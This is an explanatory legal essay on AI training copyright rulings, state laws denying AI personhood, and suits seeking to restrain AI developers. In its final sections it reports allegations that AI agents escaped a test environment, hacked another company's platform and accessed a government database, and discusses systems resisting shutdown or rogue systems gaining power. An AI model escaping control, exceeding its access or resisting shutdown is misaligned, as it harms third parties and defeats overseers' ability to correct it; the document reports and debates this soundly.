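Anthropic downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books. It later bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away. It kept the files in a central library and trained the language models behind Claude on selections from it. The novelist Andrea Bartz and two non-fiction authors sued. In the Northern District of California's *Order on Fair Use* (23 June 2025), Judge William Alsup ruled that the training and the scanning were fair use, but that building a permanent library from pirated books was not. He ordered a trial on that claim.

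The authors introduced the comparison with human learning. They argued that training Claude's models was like training any person to read and write, so they should be able to forbid the training. Alsup used the same comparison to reject their argument, writing that authors cannot stop people from learning from their books and that it "would be unthinkable" to charge readers each time they reread a book, remember it or draw on it in their own writing.

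Alsup made a similar comparison when he considered the market for the authors' books. The authors predicted that Claude would lead to an explosion of competing books. Alsup assumed they were right, but thought their complaint was no different from one about "training schoolchildren to write well". He wrote that the Copyright Act does not protect authors against competition.

His ruling on the purpose of the copying did not depend on the comparison with schoolchildren. He had already called the training transformative, "spectacularly so", because Anthropic used the books to map statistical relationships between pieces of text so that a model could produce new text. He also stressed that the authors did not accuse Claude of giving users infringing copies, and wrote that this would be a different case if they had. The comparison mattered more to his ruling on the market, where it was his main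 answer to the argument about competing books, supported by one earlier Ninth Circuit decision.

Alsup did not find that a model learns the way a person does. He was answering an argument, and he described training in statistical terms. The comparison with human learning also leaves out the copying, which is why Anthropic needed a fair use defence. Someone who reads a library book does not copy it, but Anthropic copied the books it selected so many times that it said even estimating the number would be impractical.

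The comparison did not excuse the piracy either. Alsup noted that readers may have to pay to get a book in the first place, and that the Copyright Act has no exception for AI companies.

### Kadrey v. Meta: the comparison fails and the company still wins

Thirteen authors, including Sarah Silverman and Junot Díaz, sued Meta for training its Llama models on books from pirate libraries. Judge Vince Chhabria of the Northern District of California ruled two days after Alsup. In his *Order Denying the Plaintiffs’ Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025), he called the schoolchildren comparison "inapt" and said that teaching children to write is "not remotely like" creating a product that lets one person generate countless competing works with very little time or creativity.

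Chhabria also rejected a version of the comparison that would have hurt Meta. Law professors supporting the authors argued that training a model on a book is like a person reading it, so Meta had used the books for their ordinary purpose and its use was not transformative. Chhabria answered that a model in training predicts a missing word, adjusts according to whether it was right, and repeats this billions or trillions of times, which is not how people read. He added that a tool anyone can use could multiply creative work far more than teaching individual people does. He found Meta's use highly transformative.

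In both cases, the authors' side made the comparison. Alsup accepted it and ruled for Anthropic. Chhabria rejected it, which helped Meta on the question of the copying's purpose and would have helped the authors on the question of its market effect if they had brought the evidence.

In Kadrey v. Meta, Judge Chhabria thought the authors' best argument was market dilution, meaning that cheap AI-generated books could crowd out human ones. He expected this to affect the typical romance or spy novel more than a famous author's work. But the authors had not mentioned dilution in their complaint and had no evidence that Llama was likely to reduce their sales. Meta's expert examined sales shortly after the release of Llama 3 and found no discernible effect.

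The authors' two main arguments also failed. The first was that Llama could reproduce text from their books, but even when experts tried to force it to, it would not generate more than about 50 words from any of them. The second was that the authors had lost the chance to sell licences for AI training. Chhabria rejected this because every fair use case involves a licence fee that the copier did not pay, so counting that loss would let copyright owners win every time. Alsup had likewise held that the Act does not entitle authors to that market.

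Chhabria tried to limit how others could use his ruling. He wrote that it did not establish that Meta's training was lawful, only that these authors "made the wrong arguments" and lacked evidence for the right one. The case was not a class action, so the ruling affected only the thirteen authors who sued.

But he also wrote that training on protected works without permission will probably be illegal in most cases. Goodwin's *Northern District of California Judge Rules That Meta’s Training of AI Models...* (2025), a law firm's note, correctly describes his remarks on market dilution as dicta, since Meta would have won whether or not dilution counts. According to Publishers Weekly, the authors' lawyers nevertheless presented his general remarks about AI companies as something "the court ruled".

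The outcomes listed in the US Copyright Office's index of fair use decisions reveal little about the judges' reasoning. The entry for Alsup's order, *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC*, gives the outcome as "Mixed Result" because of the pirated library. The entry for Chhabria's, *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, gives "Fair use found". Someone who read only those labels would wrongly think Chhabria was more sympathetic to AI training than Alsup.

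### Does a machine have a right to learn?

The technology blog Techdirt welcomed Alsup's order in *Judge Alsup*, a post it filed under "right-to-read dept". The order does not support a right for machines, though a reader could infer one from that heading, which is not a legal argument. Alsup's passage about reading describes what people have done for centuries, and the party claiming fair use was Anthropic, a company that had made copies. Neither judge had to decide whether software can hold a right, and nobody had claimed one for Claude or Llama.

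On the other side, the Copyright Alliance, which represents creators and publishers, called the schoolchildren comparison "absurd" in *Fair Use Decision Fumbles Training Analysis but Sends Clear Piracy Message* and quoted Chhabria against it. Chhabria can soundly be cited to show that another judge disagreed, but his view has no more authority than Alsup's, since both are trial judges. Anyone who relies on him for the differences between models and readers also has to address the fact that those differences counted in Meta's favour.

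Ross Intelligence's lawyer made the comparison before an appeals court in June 2026. He told the judges that Ross had taught a machine "how to think like a lawyer", and they appeared sceptical, according to the law firm Stevens & Lee's report on the hearing, *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model on Copyrighted...*.

### What Ross copied

Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a database that lawyers use to find court decisions. Westlaw's editors write headnotes, short summaries of points of law that appear above a decision and link to the relevant passage. Three computer science students from the University of Toronto founded Ross to build a search engine that would answer plain-language legal questions. The search engine returned passages from court decisions, which are free of copyright, and did not write anything new.

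To train its program, Ross hired a company called LegalEase to produce about 25,000 memos. Each contained a legal question and four to six passages from court decisions, labelled as great, good, topical or irrelevant answers. The writers based many of the questions on Westlaw headnotes, and the "great" answer was most often the passage that Westlaw had linked to the headnote. Ross then converted the memos into a form the program could use.

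Judge Stephanos Bibas, an appeals judge sitting as a trial judge in Delaware, ruled in February 2025 that Ross had infringed the copyright in 2,243 headnotes and that this was not fair use. Sag (2025), in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*, quotes his warning that "only non-generative AI is before me today". When the plaintiffs in *Bartz* cited the ruling, Judge Alsup distinguished it because Ross's AI was not generative. Bibas also allowed an immediate appeal on the main legal questions, whereas Judge Conway had refused to allow one in the Character.AI case.

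On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit upheld his ruling. In *Opinion of the Court*, Montgomery-Reeves (2026) wrote for the three judges that the headnotes were original enough for copyright and that Ross's use of them was not fair use. She relied on the undisputed evidence that Ross "aspired to be a direct competitor" and used the headnotes for a "highly similar purpose". Ross had advertised its service against Westlaw at similar prices, and some law firms had switched. On appeal, Ross did not dispute that LegalEase and its subcontractor had copied headnotes or that it was responsible for what they did, so the judges did not have to decide either point.

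The comparison with human learning could hardly have changed this result, because people did the copying when LegalEase's writers turned the headnotes into questions. If Ross had used the same memos to train human researchers for a cheaper rival to Westlaw, it would still have copied a competitor's work to compete with it. Montgomery-Reeves wrote that the program had to "learn" which passages answered a question, but she was describing the technology, and her reasoning did not depend on the word.

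### "AI training is not fair use"

Ross had tried to make the case about much more than headnotes. Its lawyer warned the Third Circuit that Bibas's ruling "brings into question the core technology of the AI revolution" (Third Circuit hearing transcript, 2026). Ross's opening brief had called its use of the headnotes "spectacularly transformative" (Bloomberg Law, *Ross Urges 3rd Cir. to Reverse First AI Training Fair Use Ruling*, 2025), which is very close to Alsup's phrase.

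Ross also relied on documents that were not rulings. It told the judges that Anthropic's court filings in a dispute with the Defense Department confirmed the importance of fair use to national security, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ross Invokes Anthropic National Security Clash in Fair Use Case* (2026). It later cited a Justice Department statement on AI, but Thomson Reuters answered that the statement did not support Ross's defence, as Law360's *Thomson Reuters Says DOJ AI Stance Doesn't Back Ross* reports.

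The judges did not accept that framing. Montgomery-Reeves called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". Some coverage kept Ross's framing anyway, but with the other side as the winner. Futurism's headline was *Court Finds That Using Copyrighted Material as AI Training Data Is Not Fair Use* (Tangermann, 2026). The article identifies Ross as a legal research company and calls the decision "heavily nuanced", but the headline presents a ruling about one search tool as a rule for every AI system. Law360's headline, *3rd Circ. Calls Westlaw AI Fight 'Ordinary Copyright Case'*, was accurate.

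Mills (2026), in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*, attributes a different rule to the court, that training is not fair use if a market for licensing the material exists or is emerging. Thomson Reuters had argued that Ross harmed such a market. But the judges based the holding stated at the start of their opinion on competition and a similar purpose. A rule about licensing markets would apply to far more companies and contradict both Alsup and Chhabria.

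Lawyers can still reasonably argue about what *Ross* means for chatbots. In *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, the Copyright Alliance's Madigan (2026) treats the case as a warning, a prediction that does not misstate the holding. In *First AI Copyright Appeal’s Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue*, written before the hearing, Jahner (2026) listed the main differences from generative AI cases: Ross's AI was not generative, the headnotes were not very creative, and Ross competed more directly with its source.

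Some of those differences favour novelists and others favour AI companies. A novelist has a stronger claim than Thomson Reuters on the nature of the work, because the law protects fiction more than legal summaries. OpenAI or Anthropic has a stronger defence than Ross on the purpose of the use, because a chatbot does many things that a novel does not. The outcome on market harm depends largely on whether later judges follow Chhabria and count competition from books that resemble the originals without copying them.

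Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court was wrong about merger, the doctrine that copyright does not protect wording when there are very few ways to express an idea. The objection is mainly about whether anyone should own a one-sentence summary of a legal rule, and it would still apply if Ross had printed the headnotes in a book.

### What the suits have settled

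Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* describes *Ross* as the first US appeals court ruling on whether AI training can be fair use. The ruling binds federal trial courts in Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Delaware and the US Virgin Islands. A company there that copies a competitor's protected material to build a similar tool now has a weak fair use defence. The court did not decide whether a company may train a generative model on novels or news.

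Even a clear answer on fair use would cover only a small part of AI governance. These suits decide whether companies must pay for what they copy, not whether their systems are safe or who is liable when one causes harm. Chhabria pointed out that a company that loses on fair use can often carry on by buying a licence, and has to stop only if it cannot or will not pay. He called it "ridiculous" to suggest that rulings against the companies would stop the technology.

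The largest payment came from *Bartz*, a case that Anthropic had partly won. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion before the trial over its pirated library, and Mills reports that the court approved the settlement in July 2026. The agreement, which the parties announced in September 2025, provided about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. Anthropic also agreed to destroy the pirated files. The authors gave up claims over its past conduct, but not over anything Claude might produce.

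The risk Anthropic faced at trial helps explain the sum. A jury can award up to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement, so damages for that many books could in theory have reached $75 billion.

Before the settlement, Alsup had ruled that the training was fair use, and the trial would have been about the pirated copies in Anthropic's library. The settlement is therefore a poor benchmark for developers "training on unlicensed material", though Mills calls it one. A developer that bought its books, as Anthropic later did, would face a different claim.

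The settlement is not a precedent either. It is a contract in which one side pays and the other gives up its claims, and neither has to admit that it was wrong. A judge had to approve it because it binds class members who took no part in the negotiations, but in approving a settlement a judge decides whether the terms are fair to those members, not whether the defendant, here Anthropic, broke the law. Other companies may use the price as a guide when they negotiate, but no court has to follow it. The settlement also meant that the Ninth Circuit would not review Alsup's comparison with readers and schoolchildren in this case.

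On 4 December 2026 the Second Circuit in New York revived two publishers' suit against OpenAI, setting aside a trial judge's dismissal and sending the case back (McDermott, 2026, *Second Circuit Gives Publishers Second Chance in Copyright Suit Against OpenAI*). The judge had found that the publishers lacked standing under Article III of the Constitution, which requires a concrete harm. PETA's macaque had met that requirement. Because the appeals court ruled on standing, its decision is not authority on whether OpenAI infringed anyone's copyright or whether its training was fair use.

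The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, has its first generative AI case, which concerns Google and AI summaries of news. *CJEU Advocate General Outlines Copyright Limits for AI News Summaries* (McDermott, 2026) reports that Advocate General Maciej Szpunar gave his opinion on 3 November 2026. An Advocate General's opinion is advice that the judges often follow but do not have to, so a headline calling it a European ruling would be premature. The eventual judgment will bind courts across the EU on the meaning of EU copyright law, which has a list of specific exceptions and no general fair use defence.

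## State laws that deny AI legal personhood

No US court in the cases described so far had to decide whether an AI system can be a legal person. The legislatures of Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have addressed that question directly by passing laws that deny AI personhood. Legislators elsewhere have proposed longer bills that would also declare AI nonsentient or hold people responsible for the harm it causes.

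The earliest state laws denying AI legal personhood came mostly from opposition to legal rights for animals and nature, and several sponsors of later laws say they want to stop companies from blaming their software. There is little sign in the sponsors' statements that they were responding to Stephen Thaler's suits.

### Two prohibitions and two definitions

Idaho's governor signed the first state law denying AI legal personhood on 31 March 2022, eight months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026) quotes both sentences of the law. The first sentence bars Idaho from granting personhood to AI, "nonhuman animals", inanimate objects and "environmental elements". The second protects companies, towns and other bodies that Idaho already recognised as legal persons. The sponsor, Tammy Nichols, added the second sentence and the word "nonhuman" after her first draft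 denied personhood to "animals", a category that includes people.

Utah Code's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) bars governmental entities from recognising legal personhood in eleven categories, including AI, land, bodies of water, weather, plants and nonhuman animals. Utah Code's *Legal Personhood* (2024) defines "governmental entity" to include the courts and the Legislature. Legal personhood means the rights and obligations of either an individual or a non-individual person, so an AI system in Utah cannot have even the status of a company.

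North Dakota and Tennessee only changed the definition of "person" in their state codes. North Dakota's original bill would have barred new grants of personhood to AI, corporations and government bodies, but legislators replaced that text. The North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *House Bill No. 1361*, as enacted in 2023, excludes AI, animals, inanimate objects and environmental elements from the definition. Tennessee's April 2026 law excludes AI, algorithms, software, hardware and any type of machine, according to the legislation tracker FastDemocracy.

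A definition sets how judges read a word in the state's statutes. If a Tennessee statute allows "a person" to bring a claim, an AI system cannot bring it. But the definition does not expressly forbid judges to recognise a right from another source, such as judge-made law. Liebman leaves North Dakota out of his study for this reason, which also applies to Tennessee. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) describes all four laws as "broadly precluding AI from holding rights", which fits Utah much better than North Dakota.

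All four laws have little immediate effect, because AI systems had no legal rights to lose. They also cannot change federal law, which decides who counts as an inventor or an author. A later legislature can repeal any of them, although The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* says that every such law closes the question "permanently".

### How many states?

Published counts differ because writers include different kinds of law and stopped counting at different times. Liebman counts two statutes, Idaho's and Utah's. The Regulatory Review counts "at least nine" states with laws or bills. It lists Tennessee's bill as pending, but that bill has since become law. AI Frontiers counted twelve states with bills since 2022, four of which had passed them. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, an online summary of a report on these bills, gives the same figures.

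Two weeks after the AI Frontiers article, Kentucky state representative Adrielle Camuel announced another bill (James, 2026, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*). The best current tally is therefore four laws, two of which are only definitions, and bills in at least twelve states, or thirteen if Kentucky was not already counted.

The bills are of roughly two types. Older bills in Washington and South Carolina, and one in Missouri, copy Utah's list of eleven categories. Newer bills in Ohio and Wisconsin, and a second one in Missouri, deal only with AI, declare it nonsentient and list things it may not do, such as marry or own property. Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed an AI bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026.

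### Ohio's House Bill 469, section by section

Representative Thaddeus Claggett introduced the most widely discussed bill in September 2025. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* (2025) has twelve sections.

Section 1 defines "AI" as any software or machine that can simulate humanlike cognitive functions, such as problem solving, and produce outputs from data or rules. *What's in Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood* (Evans, 2025) cites a cybersecurity specialist at Cleveland State University who pointed out that this would include spellcheck and GPS navigation. An "owner" is anyone who creates, controls, deploys or operates the system, so a single chatbot could have several owners. The section also defines "emergent properties", but *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (Strohacker, 2025), written for the legislature's research office, notes that the rest of the bill never uses the term.

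Section 2 declares AI systems "nonsentient entities for all purposes under the laws of this state". It denies them personhood and bars anyone from considering them conscious or self-aware. Section 3 voids any marriage between an AI system and a human or another AI system. Section 4 voids the appointment of an AI system as a company's officer, director or manager.

Section 5 prevents AI systems from owning property, including intellectual property. Anything a system generates belongs to "the person responsible for the AI system's development, deployment, or operation". Those could be three different people, and the bill doesn't specify which has priority. The section would not have helped Thaler, because a state cannot create a federal copyright in a picture with no human author.

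Section 6 makes "the owner or user who directed or employed the AI" responsible for harm from an AI system, even if someone misused it. Developers and manufacturers can be liable for defects, but not for a user's misuse unless there is proof of negligence or a design defect. Under Section 7, owners must supervise systems that could affect people's welfare, property or safety, and failing to do so may be negligence.

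Sections 6 and 7 are hard to reconcile, because if owners are liable for all harm under section 6, nobody would need to prove that they were careless under section 7. Under this stricter reading, a company like Air Canada would have to pay for its chatbot's mistake even if it had taken every reasonable precaution. In a case like *Garcia*, however, the company might use the words "or user" to argue that the boy had directed the chatbot himself, which would leave his mother to prove negligence or a defective design.

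Section 8 states that an AI system cannot be liable for anything. Section 9 tells developers, manufacturers and owners to prioritise safety, and says that risk assessments "may be required" without saying by whom. Under section 10, a company cannot escape liability just by labelling its system "aligned" or "ethically trained".

Parent companies normally do not have to pay their subsidiaries' debts. Under Section 11, a plaintiff could hold a parent liable only by showing that it deliberately underfunded a subsidiary to avoid paying damages, that someone used the corporate structure to hide liability, or that the parent controlled the AI decisions while using other companies to shield itself from liability. The section also bars companies from using exemptions in Ohio law to evade responsibility for direct harm. Section 12 requires owners or developers to report deaths, serious injuries and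 major property damage to "the relevant authorities", but it names no agency and sets no penalty.

The bill's rules on who pays are mainly in sections 6, 7 and 11. All three sections would work without the declarations about sentience and personhood.

TechNet, a trade group whose members include leading AI companies, told legislators that the liability rules posed "an existential risk" for developers and that existing law already covered defective design. After a committee hearing in November 2025, Claggett said he would amend the bill, starting with the definition of AI. Ohio was not among the four states with laws denying AI legal personhood when AI Frontiers published its count in September 2026.

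### What the sponsors said

Liebman's account of the Idaho and Utah hearings, based on the recordings, does not mention Thaler or any other AI case. Nichols told Idaho legislators that the agriculture industry had brought the issue to her because it feared legal rights for farm animals. She conceded that nobody was seeking nonhuman personhood in Idaho and called her bill "proactive". Her example involving machines was a planned robot brothel in Texas whose owners, she said, had wanted to give the robots workers' rights. Liebman thinks the sponsors' examples were misleading and meant to create a moral panic.

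Bloomberg Law's *Conspiracy Theories Give a Boost to State Efforts to Tackle AI* (2023) reports that North Dakota's law was motivated by a fear that digital systems would replace human government. In Ohio, Claggett told Evans that only humans are made in the image of God, and that courts must be able to say "it is the human who transgressed". Strohacker's official analysis of Claggett's bill cites no court case. SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight* reports that Cody Maynard, the Oklahoma sponsor, said AI "should not have any more rights than a hammer would" and that companies should not be able to shift blame for accidents onto it. He called AI a tool, as many readers of the Thaler rulings do, but his stated reasons were companies' liability and confusion about AI companions.

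Litigation is most likely to have had an indirect influence in Tennessee. The Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) refers in its title to deaths linked to AI companions, and suits such as *Garcia* had drawn attention to such deaths. But the new definition of "person" would not have affected Garcia's claims, because she sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google, not the chatbot.

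AI cases therefore seem to have played little part in these laws. Idaho passed its law before the Federal Circuit ruled in *Thaler v. Vidal*, and even the later sponsors did not need that ruling, because no one in the case had asked the court to recognize a machine as a legal person.

### The elephant case behind Utah's law

A court case about an elephant did influence one sponsor, Walt Brooks of Utah. The Nonhuman Rights Project, an animal-rights group, had asked New York's courts to free the elephant, Happy, from the Bronx Zoo and lost in the state's highest court in 2022. Brooks cited that case and a Brazilian river that had gained legal personhood, according to KSL's *Utah passes new bill to define personhood amid environmentalist pushback*.

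Brooks treated a failed suit as a warning of what might come. The group did not see the suit as a complete failure either. Davis, in *NhRP argues Utah court must allow H.B. 249 lawsuit to proceed*, calls the two judges' dissents in Happy's favour "historic". A dissent does not bind any court, but it can encourage another plaintiff to sue. Utah's law now requires judges to refuse such a plaintiff.

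The law also affects people with no interest in elephants or AI, such as the Utah residents who want legal personhood for the shrinking Great Salt Lake as a way to get more water to it. In Washington State, a representative proposed his bill three months after Everett voters gave legal rights to the Snohomish River. The bill would deny personhood to AI, weather and astronomical objects, among other things.

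In January 2025 the group sued to overturn Utah's law. The Nonhuman Rights Project (2025) argued that the law violates the state constitution's separation of powers because it dictates legal conclusions to judges. This argument is difficult because legislatures often change rules that judges have made. The State of Utah (2025) replied that the plaintiffs had no standing and that the dispute was a political question, which elected officials should settle. Liebman reports that the trial judge dismissed the suit in May 2025 because it was not one the court could decide, so the dismissal cannot be cited as a ruling that the law is constitutional. The Regulatory Review describes the case as pending, without mentioning the dismissal.

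Judges in animal cases have often said that legislatures should decide personhood, much as the D.C. Circuit left the question of machine authorship to Congress. Liebman thinks judges should stop deferring in this way because the legislators in Idaho and Utah were so poorly informed. But a badly informed debate is a reason to write a better statute, and it doesn't show that judges should decide instead.

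### Embryos and AI

In *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, Kalantry (2025) connects the AI laws with abortion. She points out that Idaho and Utah deny personhood to AI but protect embryos, and argues that legislators in both states base personhood on human genes. On that view, every genetically human being is a person and nothing else is, so an embryo qualifies and AI does not. She objects that this theory cannot explain why companies, which have no genes, are legal persons in both states.

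The wording of the laws gives her some support. Utah's AI law defines a human being as a member of the species *Homo sapiens*, and Idaho's abortion law uses the same term for an organism "from fertilization until live birth". Brooks told her that "pre-birth entities are persons". But Nichols's office sent her a religious rather than genetic justification, based on human dignity and "the Creator".

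Kalantry overstates the law when she writes that Idaho and Utah have both passed laws "declaring that embryos are people". Idaho's murder law covers the killing of an embryo or fetus, and Utah's homicide law covers the killing of an unborn child at any stage. Utah also has a policy statement that refers to "unborn persons". But who counts as a person varies from statute to statute, and Idaho's bill to give embryos full personhood was only a proposal when she wrote.

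Kalantry's objection about companies is stronger against the sponsors' slogans than against their statutes. A legislator can consistently hold that all humans are persons by right, that companies are persons because this is useful, and that making AI a person would not be useful. Kalantry's approach is similar. She follows the law professor Jessica Berg, who would grant personhood to nonhuman entities if they have morally relevant interests, such as avoiding suffering, or if granting it benefits people. She concludes that AI currently meets neither condition, so she agrees with the states that it should not be a legal person now, but she does not accept their reasons.

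The embryo comparison also explains the early laws better than the recent ones, because support for these measures no longer follows the party divide over abortion. By Liebman's count, Republicans in Idaho and Utah combined voted 162 to 5 for the laws, and Democrats voted 34 to 3 against them. But Tennessee's House passed its AI law by 93 votes to 2, so many Democrats must have voted for it, and the sponsor of Kentucky's measure is a Democrat.

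### Would a ban keep people accountable?

The best argument for the bans is that if an AI system were a legal person, its developer might argue that victims should sue the system, which has no assets. Legislators could require the system to carry insurance, but Kalantry doubts that developers would fund it adequately. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, told Ohio legislators that Claggett's bill would close "a dangerous loophole" for companies that blame their AI agents.

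The worry is reasonable, but a ban on personhood does not by itself settle who must pay. A company can win or lose even when everyone agrees that its chatbot is not a person, as *Moffatt* and the Hangzhou ruling showed. Idaho's law does not specify who is liable for a chatbot's mistakes. California's AB 316, which Kalantry mentions, is more direct because it stops defendants from using the AI's autonomy as a defence, whether or not the AI is a person.

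AI Frontiers describes the opposite risk, that an advanced agent might cause harm that nobody can show was a particular human's fault. The researchers Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein have argued that letting such systems own property and make contracts would give them something the law could take away. This partly answers the objection that software does not fear punishment, because a system with its own goals might obey the law to keep its money or computing power. But nobody has shown that legal penalties would influence AI systems this way. The article also acknowledges that rogue systems could use property rights to gain power and that a company could create large numbers of digital voters. It concludes that today's language models probably should not be legal persons, but legislatures should keep the option open.

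### Declaring that AI is not conscious

Critics also object that legislators cannot settle a scientific question by voting on it. The Regulatory Review cites a survey of 582 AI researchers, whose median estimate was a 25 to 30 per cent chance that AI would have some form of inner experience within a decade. It recommends a sunset clause, which would make a law expire unless legislators renewed it, or an automatic review if the science changed, and points to Britain's standing committee on animal sentience.

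This objection is stronger against the Ohio bill than against the four existing laws. None of those laws mentions consciousness or sentience, so it is inaccurate to cite them as declarations that AI has no inner life. Legal personhood doesn't require a mind, since companies have it. Even the Ohio bill's declaration would apply only "under the laws of this state" and could not change what AI systems are. It could still discourage Ohio officials from considering new evidence, for example if someone proposed a law against mistreating AI systems.

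### Rights and the off-switch

Some opponents of AI rights are more concerned about safety than lawsuits. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, and Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, have warned that rights could make it harder to shut down a dangerous system. Hoel and Aguirre also argue against AI personhood in *The Rights Monster* (November 2026).

Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, reply that US law could give an AI system rights and still let people switch it off. They imagine a future AI system with the status of a natural person and a strong right to continued existence. Courts already balance one person's rights against another's safety, and the state can detain people if it follows the fair procedures that due process requires. Alexander and Simon distinguish a kill switch, which would delete the system permanently, from an off-switch,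 which would suspend it and save its state so that someone could restart it. They think the law might restrict deletion but would allow suspension in almost every situation that matters for safety, subject to regular review.

They add that a system with rights might cooperate with a shutdown that one without rights would resist. Much of their practical case depends on this prediction about future systems, because a legal right to shut a system down is of little use if the system can prevent it. Their legal argument also depends on courts acting quickly enough, since a judge who paused a shutdown to hear the AI system's side could defeat the purpose of the shutdown. They do not advocate giving rights to current systems or building systems that would deserve them.

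The principles they rely on come from cases about human beings, so applying them to AI is an argument by analogy. Other writers cite the Thaler litigation more directly. Liebman, who criticises the bans, writes that no court has recognised AI as a person and cites *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, which he describes as holding that AI "cannot hold the copyright" in its works. Kalantry, who opposes AI personhood, makes the same point and cites the Copyright Office's report on AI. Both are right that no court has recognised AI as a person, but neither source decided whether AI could be one. Thaler wanted the copyright for himself, and the D.C. Circuit ruled on the meaning of "author".

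## Suits that ask courts to restrain AI companies

Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee passed statutes setting rules about AI, while others are asking judges to make rules for AI companies directly. In September 2026 Florida asked a judge to restrict what OpenAI may build, and eight more states sued the company in October. On 12 November four nonprofits asked a California court to stop five companies from developing more advanced models.

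Public Citizen, one of the four nonprofits, says on the web page for its *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026) that litigation in general can "impact policy and meaningfully slow abuses of power". In mid-November, Florida's request was still pending and no court had ruled on the nonprofits' suit, so nobody can yet cite either for a rule about AI.

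### The nonprofits' suit in San Francisco

The plaintiffs are Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI, whose representative had supported Ohio's personhood bill. They sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division under California's Unfair Competition Law (Irreplaceable Education Fund, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026). That law lets a judge stop business practices that are "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent". A practice is unlawful if it breaks some other law, so a plaintiff can use the Unfair Competition Law to enforce that other law.

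The nonprofits call five practices unlawful, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026):

1. letting AI systems improve themselves repeatedly;
2. developing artificial general intelligence, which would match or exceed people at most mental tasks, or superintelligence;
3. deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks;
4. deploying systems that hack other people's computers;
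5. deploying systems that can escape their developers' control.

They also argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, a legal wrong that covers harm to a community's health or comfort. A factory that pollutes a town's air is a standard example.

The hacking claim has the clearest basis, because existing laws forbid breaking into computers. The nonprofits allege that in July hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and hacked another company's platform, and that OpenAI did not find out until days later. They also allege that AI agents gained access to an Australian government healthcare database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. In *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, a commentary on the complaint, Hetzscholdt (2026) notes that OpenAI acknowledged the July incident.

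Hacking laws generally require someone to have acted knowingly or intentionally. OpenAI's delay in noticing supports the claim that it had lost control, but also helps the company argue that it did not knowingly break in anywhere. The nonprofits write that AI systems are "already autonomously breaking the law", but hacking laws apply to people and companies. To win, the nonprofits must show that a company's business practice was unlawful or unfair, so a ruling in their favour would not establish that software had committed a crime.

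News reports differ on what order the advocacy groups want. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that they asked the judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models. Hetzscholdt describes a narrower order, under which the companies could not develop or deploy systems more capable than their best ones on the day of the filing, and AI systems could not run research into more capable AI on their own. Under that version, a company could still release a cheaper model that was no more capable than its existing ones.

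### Company leaders' warnings as evidence

The opening pages of the complaint rely on news reports and on statements by the companies and their leaders about the dangers of AI. They cite no earlier AI rulings. Courts generally let a plaintiff use a defendant's own statements against it. These statements could help show that the companies knew of a risk, but they are weaker evidence of its size.

Some of the statements are also old. In February 2015, months before OpenAI announced its founding, Sam Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. Elon Musk's remark about "summoning the demon" dates from 2014. The nonprofits quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as putting the chance that AI goes "really, really badly" at about 25 per cent. They add that the threat includes a large biological attack, but their source for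 that is a 2023 report, published two years before the estimate.

Better evidence is a document Anthropic filed for investors two days before the suit. The nonprofits say Anthropic warned in it that a catastrophic AI incident could be too large for the whole insurance industry to insure. That statement is recent, formal and about the company's own business. Anthropic can answer that securities law encourages companies to disclose even unlikely risks.

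Hetzscholdt objects that the nonprofits treat an incomplete understanding of AI models as an inability to control them. Nobody can predict with certainty how aircraft or medicines will behave either, yet the law permits them because people can assess and manage the risks. The comparison also helps the nonprofits, since US regulators must approve an airliner or a new drug before the public uses it. It supports a similar approval system for AI, but it doesn't show that a judge can create one under a law on unfair competition.

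### Florida: from advertising claims to the approval of models

On 1 June 2026 Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and Altman in a state court in Highlands County. The ten claims include gross negligence, public nuisance and strict liability, according to Law360's *Florida AG Sues OpenAI, Says ChatGPT Is Aiding Violence*. Several others rely on Florida's consumer-protection statute, the Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act.

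The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) quotes the tests Florida judges apply under that Act. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably, to the consumer's detriment. It is unfair if it offends established public policy and is immoral, oppressive or "substantially injurious to consumers". A company that should have known its conduct was unfair or deceptive can owe up to $10,000 per violation.

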